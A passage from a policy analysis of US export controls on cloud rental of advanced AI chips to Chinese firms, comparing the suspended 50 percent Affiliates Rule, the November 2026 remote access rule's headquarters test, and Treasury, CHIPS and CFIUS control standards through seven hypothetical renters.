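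### How many firms the rule would add

WireScreen (2025), which sells data on Chinese companies, counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the rule would cover, compared with about 1,300 China-related parties already on the Entity List. It used shareholdings in its database as of October 18, 2025, and included every entity in which listed or sanctioned owners held at least 50 percent, separately or together. The total includes companies that had closed or lost their registration, so fewer are still operating. WireScreen also found that only about a third of listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold, so the additions must come largely from groups with many subsidiaries. Huawei, for example, had 131 unrestricted subsidiaries in the summer of 2025, according to WireScreen data cited by Berman and Chen in The Wire China.

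In June 2025, before BIS published the rule, Kharon estimated that a 50 percent test would add "many thousands" of companies to the 3,396 parties then on the list. Most were in Russia and China, but hundreds were in other trading and financial centers, including Singapore, the European Union, Japan and the United States. The final rule does not apply to the US companies.

These figures come from companies that sell screening tools and gain customers when a rule requires more screening, but a severalfold increase seems plausible because large companies usually have many subsidiaries. BIS expected the rule to produce only 245 additional license applications a year. Both estimates can be right, because many of the added firms buy nothing that would need a license, and some sellers will drop a restricted customer rather than apply.

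The estimates don't show how many of these firms would rent advanced chips. They cover every kind of subsidiary, from chip designers to cable factories, and probably only a small fraction would ever want several thousand AI chips.

### Objections from industry, and the replies

Companies objected mainly to the burden of finding reliable ownership data. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2025) told BIS that its members had suspended transactions while they tried to trace several layers of owners in places where reliable data was "unattainable". It argued that the rule was discouraging trade well beyond the firms it covered, because exporters were wary of customers they could not check. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, expected many more companies to need screening tools that had mostly been bought by large international firms. It pointed out that no tool has complete ownership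 data, and questioned whether full compliance would be possible if BIS punished exporters for owners that their tools had missed.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to avoid controls that only the United States imposes, because they put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. It also asked for more time and clearer guidance. BIS had put the rule into effect immediately, with a temporary license that lasted about 60 days and covered only some transactions, such as shipments to certain partner countries and dealings with some joint ventures.

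BIS acknowledged the extra cost in the rule, but argued that businesses should already be checking ownership to comply with Treasury sanctions and could buy the analysis from specialist firms. Kharon reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said loopholes had for too long allowed exports that harmed national security.

Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* quotes people with differing views of the rule. Kit Conklin, a former congressional adviser now at the supply-chain software company Exiger, said that industry had expected the rule and that it gave companies clarity. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for technology firms, warned that American companies could fall behind in AI while they were "chasing ownership records". Thea Kendler, who formerly ran export administration at Commerce, noted that companies outside sensitive industries and those that did not deal with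 China would also have to do the ownership checks.

BIS's comparison with Treasury sanctions answers part of the objection, because large banks and chipmakers already check for sanctioned owners and the ownership calculation is the same. But a company that has screened its customers for sanctioned Russian owners does not necessarily have good records on private Chinese shareholders, and better software will not help if those records are not public.

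A different criticism is that the rule is too easy to avoid. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Berman and Chen that Chinese companies could quickly restructure to get below 50 percent while keeping control in practice. A would only have to sell a little over 10 percent of B to an unlisted investor.

### The suspension

In late October 2025, US and Chinese leaders announced a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule after trade talks, according to Kharon. BIS suspended the rule on November 10. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) removed all the rule's changes to the EAR, which restored the legally distinct standard. Under the notice, the changes would return automatically on November 10, 2026, unless BIS extended the suspension.

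BIS extended the suspension a few days before the deadline. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended through January 10, 2027, but gives no reason for the extension or its length. BIS also said that it had not considered the public comments on the original rule and would do so in later rulemaking, so it had not formally answered companies' objections more than a year after they raised them.

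DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presents the extension as part of the truce, and China took matching steps. On November 9, 2026, the Chinese Commerce Ministry extended its own suspension of measures against 11 American companies by two months. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports that the ministry did this to carry out what the two governments had agreed in September trade talks. Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that two weeks later, China extended its suspension of certain limits on exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to the United States until January 27, 2027.

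BIS had announced no further change by early December. Unless it acts, the Affiliates Rule will take effect again when the suspension ends in January. Both governments appear to treat the rule as something to trade for concessions, so another extension is quite possible.

In the meantime, exporters still may not supply a company that they know is acting as a front for a listed firm, and they still need a license if they know that goods sold to a subsidiary will go on to its listed parent. Ownership by a listed firm is not enough on its own to trigger either restriction.

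### What the rule would do for cloud rentals

Ending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule would not stop B from renting chips. B would only come under the same restrictions as A, and A's listing does not prevent it from renting from an unlisted data center company.

The rule would also do little to change B's ability to buy advanced chips. Sellers already need a license to send B such chips, because its ultimate parent appears to be A, in Shanghai. The rule would add a license requirement for the other goods that A's entry covers, such as ordinary servers and software. That could make renting more attractive to B, since it would have trouble equipping even a modest data center of its own.

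The Affiliates Rule would have more effect on companies that offer computing power. Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company that BIS listed in November 2026, could set up a new subsidiary in a country to which sellers can ship advanced chips freely. Megaspeed's listing would not automatically apply to the subsidiary under the legally distinct standard, but it would under the Affiliates Rule, and sellers would then need a license to supply the subsidiary. The rule could reduce the number of chips available to rent, but it would not affect a renter that used another provider.

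BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access defines restricted customers by where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, as Morrison Foerster explains, rather than by the Affiliates Rule. The remote access rule therefore applies whether or not the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

### Borrowing the test for a limit on renting

A law on cloud rentals could require a license before a provider gives remote access to advanced chips to a listed firm, or to any company that listed firms own 50 percent or more. Treasury sanctions already show that an ownership test can work for services, and at least one AI company has adopted a version for its own customers. Axios reported that Anthropic decided, about a month before the Affiliates Rule, to cut ties with companies majority-owned by a Chinese parent. Anthropic's test depends on where the owner is based, so it does not need a list of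 restricted owners.

Congress would need to decide whether to write the ownership test into the law or to refer to the EAR. If the law restricted "entities subject to Entity List requirements", its coverage of subsidiaries would depend on whether BIS had suspended the Affiliates Rule. A test written into the law would not change with each round of trade talks, but it would be harder to correct.

Exporters check ownership before a shipment, but a cloud rental can last for months. A customer with no listed shareholders when it signs the contract might have a listed majority owner halfway through training its model. The cloud provider would have to check again during the contract, or require customers to report changes in ownership, so that it could cut off any customer that became restricted.

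Strict liability would also be harsh on a provider that opens accounts automatically. Restrictions on renting could require ownership checks only above a certain amount of computing power, which would exempt small customers such as a student renting one chip for an afternoon. Customers who want thousands of chips usually negotiate a contract, and the provider could ask for ownership documents then. Some customers would split their orders to stay below the threshold, so the provider would have to add up orders from related accounts.

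An ownership test would count only stakes held by parties on the underlying list. Stan reported that DeepSeek was still unlisted in June 2026, so even its full ownership of a subsidiary would not have counted. If BIS did list DeepSeek, however, the test would cover all of its majority-owned foreign subsidiaries at once, without BIS having to find and name each one.

The test covers two of the seven renters, A because it is on the list and B because A owns 60 percent of it. D is not covered, since A owns only 20 percent. The other Chinese investors hold another 20 percent, so even if they were all on the list, the total would be 40 percent. C has no known listed owner and can rent in its own name or through F. E and F have no listed owners either. If the law keeps the Affiliates Rule's exclusion of US companies, G is not covered. A could then rent through a subsidiary in Delaware but not through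 one in Singapore.

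## Headquarters and ultimate parent: the test adopted in November 2026

Under the remote access rule of November 2026, a company needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that will supply a large amount of computing power to a firm headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The same applies if only the firm's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule covers C, the Beijing lab, because of where it is based. Neither a name-only test nor the 50 percent ownership test covers C, because the US government has not listed C or any firm that owns it.

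### How a test for chip buyers came to cover renters

BIS introduced the headquarters test in October 2023 to control purchases. *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, the section of the EAR that first contained the test, gives "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" as one example of a restricted buyer abroad. Sellers therefore needed a license to supply a Chinese cloud company's data center in Frankfurt but, on the usual reading, did not need one to supply a German company's data center there, even if the Chinese company rented every chip in it.

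Later rules brought the test closer to covering cloud rental. In January 2025, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, added a warning sign to BIS's guidance for companies. It covered providers selling IaaS to help train certain powerful AI models for a firm that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in particular countries. A warning sign obliges a company to ask more questions but does not itself require a license. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and repealed most of it in November 2026.

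BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule caused confusion about the headquarters test. The rule had moved the test for the most powerful chips into a different section of the EAR as part of its new worldwide system, so some sellers asked whether the older requirement still applied. *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the confusion could have led companies to break the rules unintentionally.

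In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement had applied all along to Chinese companies' subsidiaries everywhere outside the United States. Crowell & Moring advised exporters to trace each customer's ultimate beneficial owners. BIS allowed bona fide data center operators that were otherwise following the rules to keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". It also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig took as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

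The guidance did not mention rentals. By then the test applied to remote users only as a licensing condition. Under the January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, applicants must list their remote users in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as remote users elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places (Federal Register, 2026). A data center that could get its chips without a license did not have to list anyone.

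### Who wrote the November rule

The Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, wrote the remote access rule and directed BIS to publish it, according to BIS (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a surprised fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was completing the rule.

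Who wrote the rule may matter when companies want to know what it means. BIS lists its own officials as contacts for questions, although other parts of the government chose the wording.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule is 132 pages long and that Commerce used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice and comment. The public can still comment until January 19, 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI" because of an executive order on terminology.

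### When a data center needs a license

The main provision is section 744.24 of the EAR, which applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers covered items with "knowledge" that a data center will use them to supply more than a set amount of computing power to restricted customers. The company that sends the chips, or in some cases the data center, applies for the license, and the renter never does.

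The rule's restrictions on data centers depend on where the customers are based, and the data center itself can be in any foreign country. Johnson mistakenly describes the rule as restricting data centers in countries under a US arms embargo. The rule separately requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers the advanced chips in EAR classification 3A090, except separate high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in classification 4A090 that contain such chips. It also covers related products that the EAR classify mainly for another feature, such as encryption, along with associated software and technology. Foreign-made products with a small enough share of US content normally fall outside the EAR. The rule removes that allowance, so a covered US-origin chip remains restricted after a foreign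 manufacturer builds it into a server.

Suppose a distributor sells 2,000 H100 chips to a data center in Japan. If the distributor has seen a contract reserving the chips for C, it knows about the restricted use and needs a license. If the buyer has said that most of its tenants are Chinese AI labs, the distributor is probably aware of a high probability of restricted use, which also counts as knowledge. If the distributor has made reasonable checks and found only Japanese customers, it does not need a license under this section.

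In its summary of the rule, BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. These checks are broader than the license requirement. A data center should look into a Chinese shareholder with a small stake in a customer, but the stake does not by itself put the customer's headquarters in China.

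The new section applies to rentals for almost any purpose. Unlike BIS's 2025 policy statement, it has no weapons or military-intelligence condition. It covers running a finished model as well as training one, so a Chinese company that serves a chatbot to customers in Europe from a large rented cluster is subject to it.

D:5 also includes countries other than China. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) counted 23 at the time, including Cyprus, although the State Department had suspended its arms embargo on the country. The group follows the State Department's list of arms embargoes, and that list prevails if the two differ. If the State Department embargoes another country, firms based there become restricted cloud customers, even if the embargo has nothing to do with AI.

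### When a data center takes a new customer

A data center may fill up with French and Japanese customers, lose some of them, and offer the space to C a year later. Although nobody ships any chips at that point, BIS requires the owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, to get a license before supplying a significant amount of computing power to C.

This works because a change of end use or end user counts as an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. The knowledge condition protects a data center operator less than it protects a distributor, because the operator signs the contract with the new customer and sends the bills.

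Data centers that were already serving restricted customers above the limit have 90 days from November 19, 2026 (until February 17, 2027) to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". A lab that started a three-month rental the day before the rule took effect could therefore finish it around the deadline and keep any model it trained.

The threat of future restrictions is an odd penalty for an activity that BIS now treats as subject to licensing. One explanation is that a data center that continues an existing service has not changed the end use of its chips, so BIS may have no new transfer to license. Refusing the data center more chips avoids that problem. The threat would worry a provider that wants to grow or to replace its chips every few years, but much less a provider that is satisfied with the chips it has.

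### How BIS will decide applications

BIS will review license applications case by case. It has often been stricter under the headquarters test for purchases, where it applied a presumption of denial to most advanced data center chips for firms headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. On paper, a Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting some chips than of buying them, although BIS has also moved to case-by-case review for sales to China of chips in the H200 class and below.

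In its summary of the new rule, BIS does not say what would persuade it to approve a rental. The older section lists the level of the technology, the customers, the compliance plans and whether a contract already existed. If BIS uses similar factors, it might approve a Chinese carmaker's rental for crash simulations and refuse a rental to a lab with military clients. It could also refuse nearly everyone. Companies will not know how strict the rule is until BIS has decided some applications.

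### How many chips make 12 million TPP

A rental counts as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. According to Nvidia's published specifications, the version of the H100 made for large servers performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A rental of these chips is therefore significant if it includes at least 758 of them.

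| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Fewest chips that exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

These speeds are for "dense" calculations, which the EAR use for TPP. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros in the data. Anyone who starts from the advertised figure will wrongly conclude that 379 H100s are enough to cross the threshold. The B200 runs somewhat faster in some of Nvidia's larger systems, where about 300 would be enough.

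Nvidia's standard servers hold eight of these chips, so the threshold comes to about 95 servers of H100s or 42 of B200s. That is far more than a university group or small company would normally rent, but far less than the tens of thousands of chips that leading labs use for their largest models.

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not how much it can use over time. DeepSeek reported that training V3, its main language model of late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A lab running 757 H100s around the clock would reach that total in about five months without crossing the threshold. By then it would be well behind the leading labs but would have a capable model.

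### Whose computing power counts toward the total

The threshold applies to the computing power supplied to the customer, not to the size of the data center. If a site with 50,000 H100s rents 500 of them to C and the rest to European firms, it supplies C with a TPP of about 7.9 million, which is below the threshold.

The outcome is less clear if the same site also rents 500 H100s to another Beijing lab. Each lab's chips are below the threshold, but together they have a TPP of 15.8 million. BIS refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in the restricted countries, which suggests counting each customer separately, but elsewhere it refers to data centers that supply significant volumes of compute to "companies" headquartered there. Morrison Foerster also uses the plural and describes the threshold as applying at a single data center. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing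 Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, uses the singular.

The word "aggregate" and the focus on the data center favor counting customers together. A cautious provider would count them that way, because counting them separately would let one site serve any number of Chinese labs with 757 H100s each. But the wording is ambiguous, and BIS should clarify it, because the two readings lead to opposite results for any data center with several mid-sized Chinese customers.

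BIS does not let providers avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the total includes "linked data centers", meaning facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider runs two such sites and gives C 500 H100s at each, it has to count all 1,000. Large cloud companies connect many of their sites, so much of a company's international network could count as one data center. Morrison Foerster suggests that these companies consider separating the computing power they supply to restricted customers from the rest.

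C could still rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers. Sharing a customer does not link the three sites in the ordinary sense, so none of them would appear to need a license. C would have trouble training one large model across all three, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and long-distance connections are slow. It could more easily use one site for training, another for experiments and the third to run its finished models.

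### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. The exception lets a Chinese retailer rent thousands of chips abroad to recommend products to its foreign customers.

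To use the exception, a data center operator has to know both who its customer is and what the customer is doing. An IaaS provider often cannot see which application a customer is running, as the inquirer told BIS in 2009.

A provider can learn something about a customer's workload from how it uses the hardware. A conventional recommender system stores a long row of numbers for each user and product, so it needs a lot of memory for the calculations it does. Once it is in use, its load rises and falls as people shop or watch. Training a large language model, by contrast, usually keeps a block of chips close to full load for weeks, with heavy traffic among the chips and very little from the public.

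These signs are not conclusive. Engineers also have to train recommender systems, and some newer ones use the same basic design as language models. A chatbot answering customers also has daily peaks. A company such as Alibaba, which has an online retail business and its own language models, could have a good reason to rent chips for recommendations and then use them for something else at night.

A careful provider would want more than the customer's word. It could put the permitted use in the contract, reserve particular servers for it, record power use and network traffic, and keep a right to inspect the software. If the customer later switched the chips to training a language model, the exception would no longer apply and the provider would need a license, but without such monitoring or inspection it might never learn of the switch.

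The exception also appears to cover data centers that were serving recommender systems before the rule, because BIS states the exception directly after the 90-day requirement. Morrison Foerster treats how the two provisions relate as a point needing discussion.

### What "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" mean

The older section does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent". It also does not put them in double quotation marks, which the EAR usually use for terms defined in part 772, their glossary, and which the section uses for "knowledge", "production" and "facility". BIS's summary of the November rule uses both terms without explaining them. The rule amends part 772, but the summary does not mention a definition of either term.

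This is a serious weakness in a test that depends on those two terms. BIS had asked the public in 2023 how to define a company's headquarters, so it was aware of the problem.

In ordinary use, a company's headquarters is the place from which its senior managers run it, which may not be where it is incorporated. Alibaba's top holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but Alibaba's headquarters is in Hangzhou, so the test clearly covers it. The ordinary meaning is much less helpful for a company with its chief executive in Singapore, its engineers in Beijing and a board that meets by video.

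The test could also cover foreign-owned firms in China, because it applies to any firm that either is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent there. If a German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary is treated as headquartered at its own head office, a data center in Japan would need a license to rent it 1,000 H100s. BIS used "headquartered" differently in a 2023 example of a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S." By that usage, the carmaker's Chinese operation might count as headquartered in Germany, but BIS did not say whether the company in its example was a branch or a separate subsidiary.

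"Ultimate parent" is clear enough when one company owns most of another. A owns 60 percent of B, so it appears to be B's ultimate parent. The term is harder to apply to a Singapore firm in which three unrelated Chinese companies each own a third, because none of them is obviously the parent. It may not apply at all to a Singapore firm owned entirely by one person living in Beijing, because a person is not a "parent company" and has no headquarters.

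The wording of the older section makes it doubtful that these cases can be solved by treating any majority owner as the parent and ignoring everyone else. The license requirement refers to an "ultimate parent company", while the section's description of how BIS reviews applications refers to firms that are not "majority-owned" by an entity headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Lawyers usually assume that regulators mean different things when they use different terms.

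### Data centers in the United States and customers on the Entity List

The rule does not cover data centers in the United States. BIS uses the words "wherever located", but only for data centers that receive chips through an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Chips shipped within the United States fall outside those terms. So do chips that arrive from Taiwan, because BIS confirmed in 2023 that its definitions of "export" and "reexport" do not include shipments into the United States.

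A data center in Virginia could therefore rent 5,000 H100s to C, or even to A, without a license under this rule, though it would still have to observe the limits on helping weapons programs and military-intelligence users. This gap in the rule lets American data centers take customers that their foreign competitors may have to turn away.

Linking data centers could push a provider over the threshold. Suppose an American provider connects a site in Virginia to one in Frankfurt and gives C 600 H100s at each. The Frankfurt chips are below the threshold on their own but above it when combined with those in Virginia. Morrison Foerster's description of linked data centers has no exception for sites in the United States, so the provider might need a license for the Frankfurt chips because of the ones it supplies from Virginia.

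The headquarters test applies in the same way whether or not a customer is on the Entity List. C does not have to be listed to come under it, and a Chinese company that persuades BIS to remove it from the list remains a restricted renter. A listed Malaysian company with no parent in a D:5 country or Macau is not a restricted renter under this test, although its listing still limits the goods it can receive. The January 2026 licensing policy is broader because it also requires data centers to screen out parties that BIS restricts by name.

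### Objections to the rule

The law firm Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about earlier data center projects for Chinese companies open to dispute. Providers that served these customers before November 2026 could face penalties if the arrangements already needed a license.

BIS could find some support in the older wording. The 2023 section required a license for chips going abroad "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. If a data center ordered 5,000 chips to carry out a contract with one Beijing lab, the chips were arguably "for" that lab. BIS also calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

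On the other side, Wiley concludes from BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions that export controls did not bar these rentals. BIS has also given providers 90 days to license their existing services, when it could have told them to stop immediately. Providers with ordinary, shared data centers seem to have the much stronger argument. The case is closer for a provider that built a site for a single Chinese tenant.

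Morrison Foerster also identifies the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key subjects for public comments. BIS would normally respond to those comments when it issues a further rule.

Many of the affected firms have offices in Singapore. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), two of the country's ministries were consulting with companies about the effect on their business, and said they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

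### Compared with the ownership test

Under the headquarters test, a new lab in Shenzhen is a restricted renter from its first day. BIS does not have to investigate the lab, gather evidence against it and win a committee vote first. Nor does it have to identify a listed owner and the size of its stake, as the 50 percent ownership test requires.

| Customer | 50 percent ownership test | Headquarters test |
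|---|---|---|
| An unlisted lab in Beijing | Not covered | Covered |
| A Singapore subsidiary that the lab owns outright | Not covered | Covered |
| A subsidiary of a listed Malaysian firm with no Chinese parent | Covered | Not covered |
| A Singapore firm in which three listed Chinese companies each own a third | Covered | Doubtful |
| A 50-50 joint venture in France between a listed Chinese company and a French one | Covered | Doubtful |

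The ownership test gives clearer answers in the last two rows, because anyone with accurate shareholder records can add up the stakes. The headquarters test is easier to apply to the first two, which are probably the more common cases among firms that want thousands of AI chips. It is also harder to avoid by selling a few shares, because it sets no fixed percentage below which a company stops being an ultimate parent.

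The drawback of the headquarters test is that it applies regardless of a customer's conduct. A Chinese hospital group that rents 800 H100s to read medical scans faces the same license requirement as a lab with army contracts. BIS can tell them apart only when it reviews their applications.

### Which of the seven renters the test covers

All seven firms want several thousand chips, enough to exceed the threshold with any current chip. If they rent from data centers outside the United States, the test clearly covers A and C, which are headquartered in China. It also covers B, since A is its majority owner and appears to be its ultimate parent.

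E is French and has no Chinese owners, so it may rent cloud capacity. F has Malaysian owners and would not itself be a restricted customer, but it plans to pass its capacity on to C, and the rule covers indirect access.

D's status is unclear. It has a Singapore address, and its Chinese investors together own only 40 percent, so it has no obvious Chinese parent. But its founders came from China, and a provider would need to know whether they now run the company from Singapore or whether important decisions still come from an office on the mainland. BIS has given providers little guidance on what evidence would settle that.

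The test also covers G, which neither earlier test did. G is a Delaware company, but its ultimate parent is A, in Shanghai, and the rule as BIS summarizes it has no exception for restricted customers incorporated in the United States. A data center in Japan would need a license to serve G, but one in Virginia would not.

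## Control without majority ownership

D, the Singapore firm whose founders moved there from China, has no majority owner and no obvious Chinese parent. The 50 percent ownership test does not cover it, but the headquarters test might. Many firms are similarly hard to classify because four facts about a company can each point to a different country.

A company's place of incorporation is the country under whose law it exists. Its owners are the people and firms that hold its shares. Its place of management is where its senior executives make decisions, which is roughly what people mean by "headquartered". Control is the power to make the company's important decisions or to choose who makes them. It usually comes with a majority of the shares, but it can also come from a right to appoint directors, shares with extra votes or a contract.

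### A Cayman parent that controls by contract

China limits or bars foreign ownership in some industries, including parts of the internet sector. Chinese internet companies that want foreign investors have long got around these limits with a structure called a variable interest entity (VIE). The founders set up a parent company in the Cayman Islands, which sells shares to investors around the world. The parent owns a Hong Kong company, which owns a service company on the mainland. A separate operating company holds the Chinese licenses and runs the business. Its shares belong to Chinese individuals, often the founders.

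The service company controls the operating company through contracts. The operating company pays it most of its profits as fees. The operating company's shareholders sign away their voting rights, pledge their shares and give the service company an option to buy the shares if Chinese law allows it. The Cayman parent then includes the operating company in its accounts, although it owns none of the operating company's shares.

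ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has an ultimate parent incorporated in the Cayman Islands and important operations in China, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's article on the legal website Chambers. ByteDance has said that international institutional investors hold about 60 percent of the company, so most of its owners are probably outside China. The headquarters test still covers it because its head office is in Beijing.

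The ownership test works badly on a VIE. If BIS listed the Cayman parent, the Affiliates Rule would extend the listing to the Hong Kong company and the service company, but not to the operating company or a Singapore subsidiary that it owned. BIS could fix this by listing the operating company too, but it would have to know which company to name.

BIS could also borrow the definition of "parent" in the Treasury's regulations for reviewing foreign investment. That definition covers anyone with half of a company's votes or a right to at least half of its profits, so it would arguably make the Cayman company the operating company's parent.

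### The outbound investment rules

The Treasury restricts American investment in Chinese firms that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, so it has had to define a Chinese firm. Since January 2025, its rules have applied to firms that are headquartered or incorporated in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or have their principal place of business there. They also apply to a firm anywhere else if Chinese persons together hold at least 50 percent of its equity, its votes or its board's voting power. Chinese persons include citizens of China, wherever they live, unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents.

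A definition of control that counts votes, board power and citizenship covers a firm whose Chinese investors own 30 percent of the shares but choose half the directors. It also covers a Paris start-up owned by two Chinese citizens who graduated from a French university, even if the start-up has never done business with China. A limit on cloud rentals that copied this definition would restrict many such firms.

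The rules also have a financial test, which covers a firm with an interest in a restricted Chinese company if at least 50 percent of the firm's revenue, net income, operating expenses or capital spending is attributable to such companies. The test works well for a Cayman parent that earns its income through contracts, but it could also cover a Tokyo investment company whose only profitable holding is a Chinese chipmaker.

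In December 2025, Congress gave the program a statutory basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. According to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the Act replaces the money test with a 50 percent test for direct or indirect ownership, though it is unclear how much difference this will make. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Act also covers firms "subject to the direction or control" of a covered party. This standard has no minimum stake, so it can cover a company that a Chinese firm runs with 10 percent of the shares, but nobody can apply it by adding up shareholdings.

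The proposed rules in the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), published in October, would require Americans to notify the Treasury of some investments and would prohibit others. They keep existing definitions where these are consistent with the Act. Comments are due by December 7. The Treasury has 450 days from the Act's passage to issue final rules, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), so the deadline is in March 2027.

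The US Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months. Investors can afford to pay lawyers to judge "direction or control" a few times a year. A large cloud provider would have to make the same judgment about many more customers, unless the limit applied only to the biggest rentals.

### The 25 percent test

Federal subsidy rules use a lower threshold. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 limits what recipients of semiconductor subsidies may do with "foreign entities of concern". Under the Commerce Department's 2023 rule, these include any firm in which parties based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea together hold at least 25 percent of the voting interest, board seats or equity. In 2024 the Energy Department adopted the same figure for battery and electric car subsidies, but it counted only stakes held by those countries' governments, which it defined to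 include senior officials and their families.

A 25 percent test covers large minority investors that a 50 percent test leaves out, and it requires a Chinese parent to sell more of its stake to fall below the threshold. A parent with 60 percent would have to sell more than 35 percent of the company, instead of a little over 10 percent.

The ownership test would also cover many companies that no Chinese shareholder controls. In 2025 the state-owned carmaker BAIC and the founder of Geely, another Chinese carmaker, together held nearly 20 percent of Mercedes-Benz. If they had bought another 6 percent, Commerce's version of the test would have made Mercedes a restricted cloud customer, even with German managers running it from Stuttgart.

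Companies can also keep their stakes just below any fixed ownership threshold. A 2024 law that forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business set the threshold at 20 percent. According to Chambers, ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the joint venture that took over the business.

### The control standard for foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, uses no minimum ownership percentage for control. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised". That power may come from a majority or a "dominant minority" of the votes, board representation, a special share, a contract or an informal agreement to act together.

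Two examples in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) show how the standard separates control from ownership. In one, two investors each own 49 percent of a partnership, but a general partner with 2 percent makes all the important decisions, so only the general partner has control. In the other, each investor can also veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on the boards of the companies it invests in, so all three have control.

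This standard covers arrangements that do not appear in a share register, such as VIE contracts. Its main false positives are likely to be firms with an ordinary venture capital investor from China. Investors often ask for vetoes over big decisions, and CFIUS's regulations exempt a few of these, such as a veto over selling all of the company's assets. Someone has to read the shareholders' agreement to tell an exempt right from one that gives control. CFIUS can demand the agreement and question the parties, while a cloud provider can only ask its customer for a copy and deny service if the customer refuses.

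### Three hard cases

Suppose A, the listed Shanghai firm, owns 49 percent of a Singapore AI lab and can appoint three of its five directors. A's stake is one percentage point below the Affiliates Rule's threshold, so it would be a red flag but would not automatically restrict the lab. The outbound rules cover the lab because A appoints 60 percent of the board. The 25 percent test and the CFIUS standard also cover it.

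The headquarters test depends on whether A is the lab's "ultimate parent". In ordinary business use, a company that can appoint most of another company's directors is its parent. But BIS has not defined the term, so the lab could argue that A is only a large shareholder. A provider that knew about the board rights would take a risk by accepting that argument.

A 49 percent stake can bring other advantages even without board rights. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, an American start-up, and Scale's founder then became Meta's chief AI officer, according to The Wire China (2026). If a Chinese company made a similar deal with a lab in Singapore, it could hire the lab's most valuable people while the lab still counted as independent under every control test.

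Suppose A and a Singapore bank each own half of a joint venture, each appoints half of its board, and major decisions need both partners' consent. All the percentage tests cover the venture. A control test might or might not, because A can block any decision but cannot make one alone. CFIUS's example of the partners with vetoes suggests that blocking power is enough. A test that required the power to decide alone would leave out every evenly split joint venture, including those set up to avoid the test.

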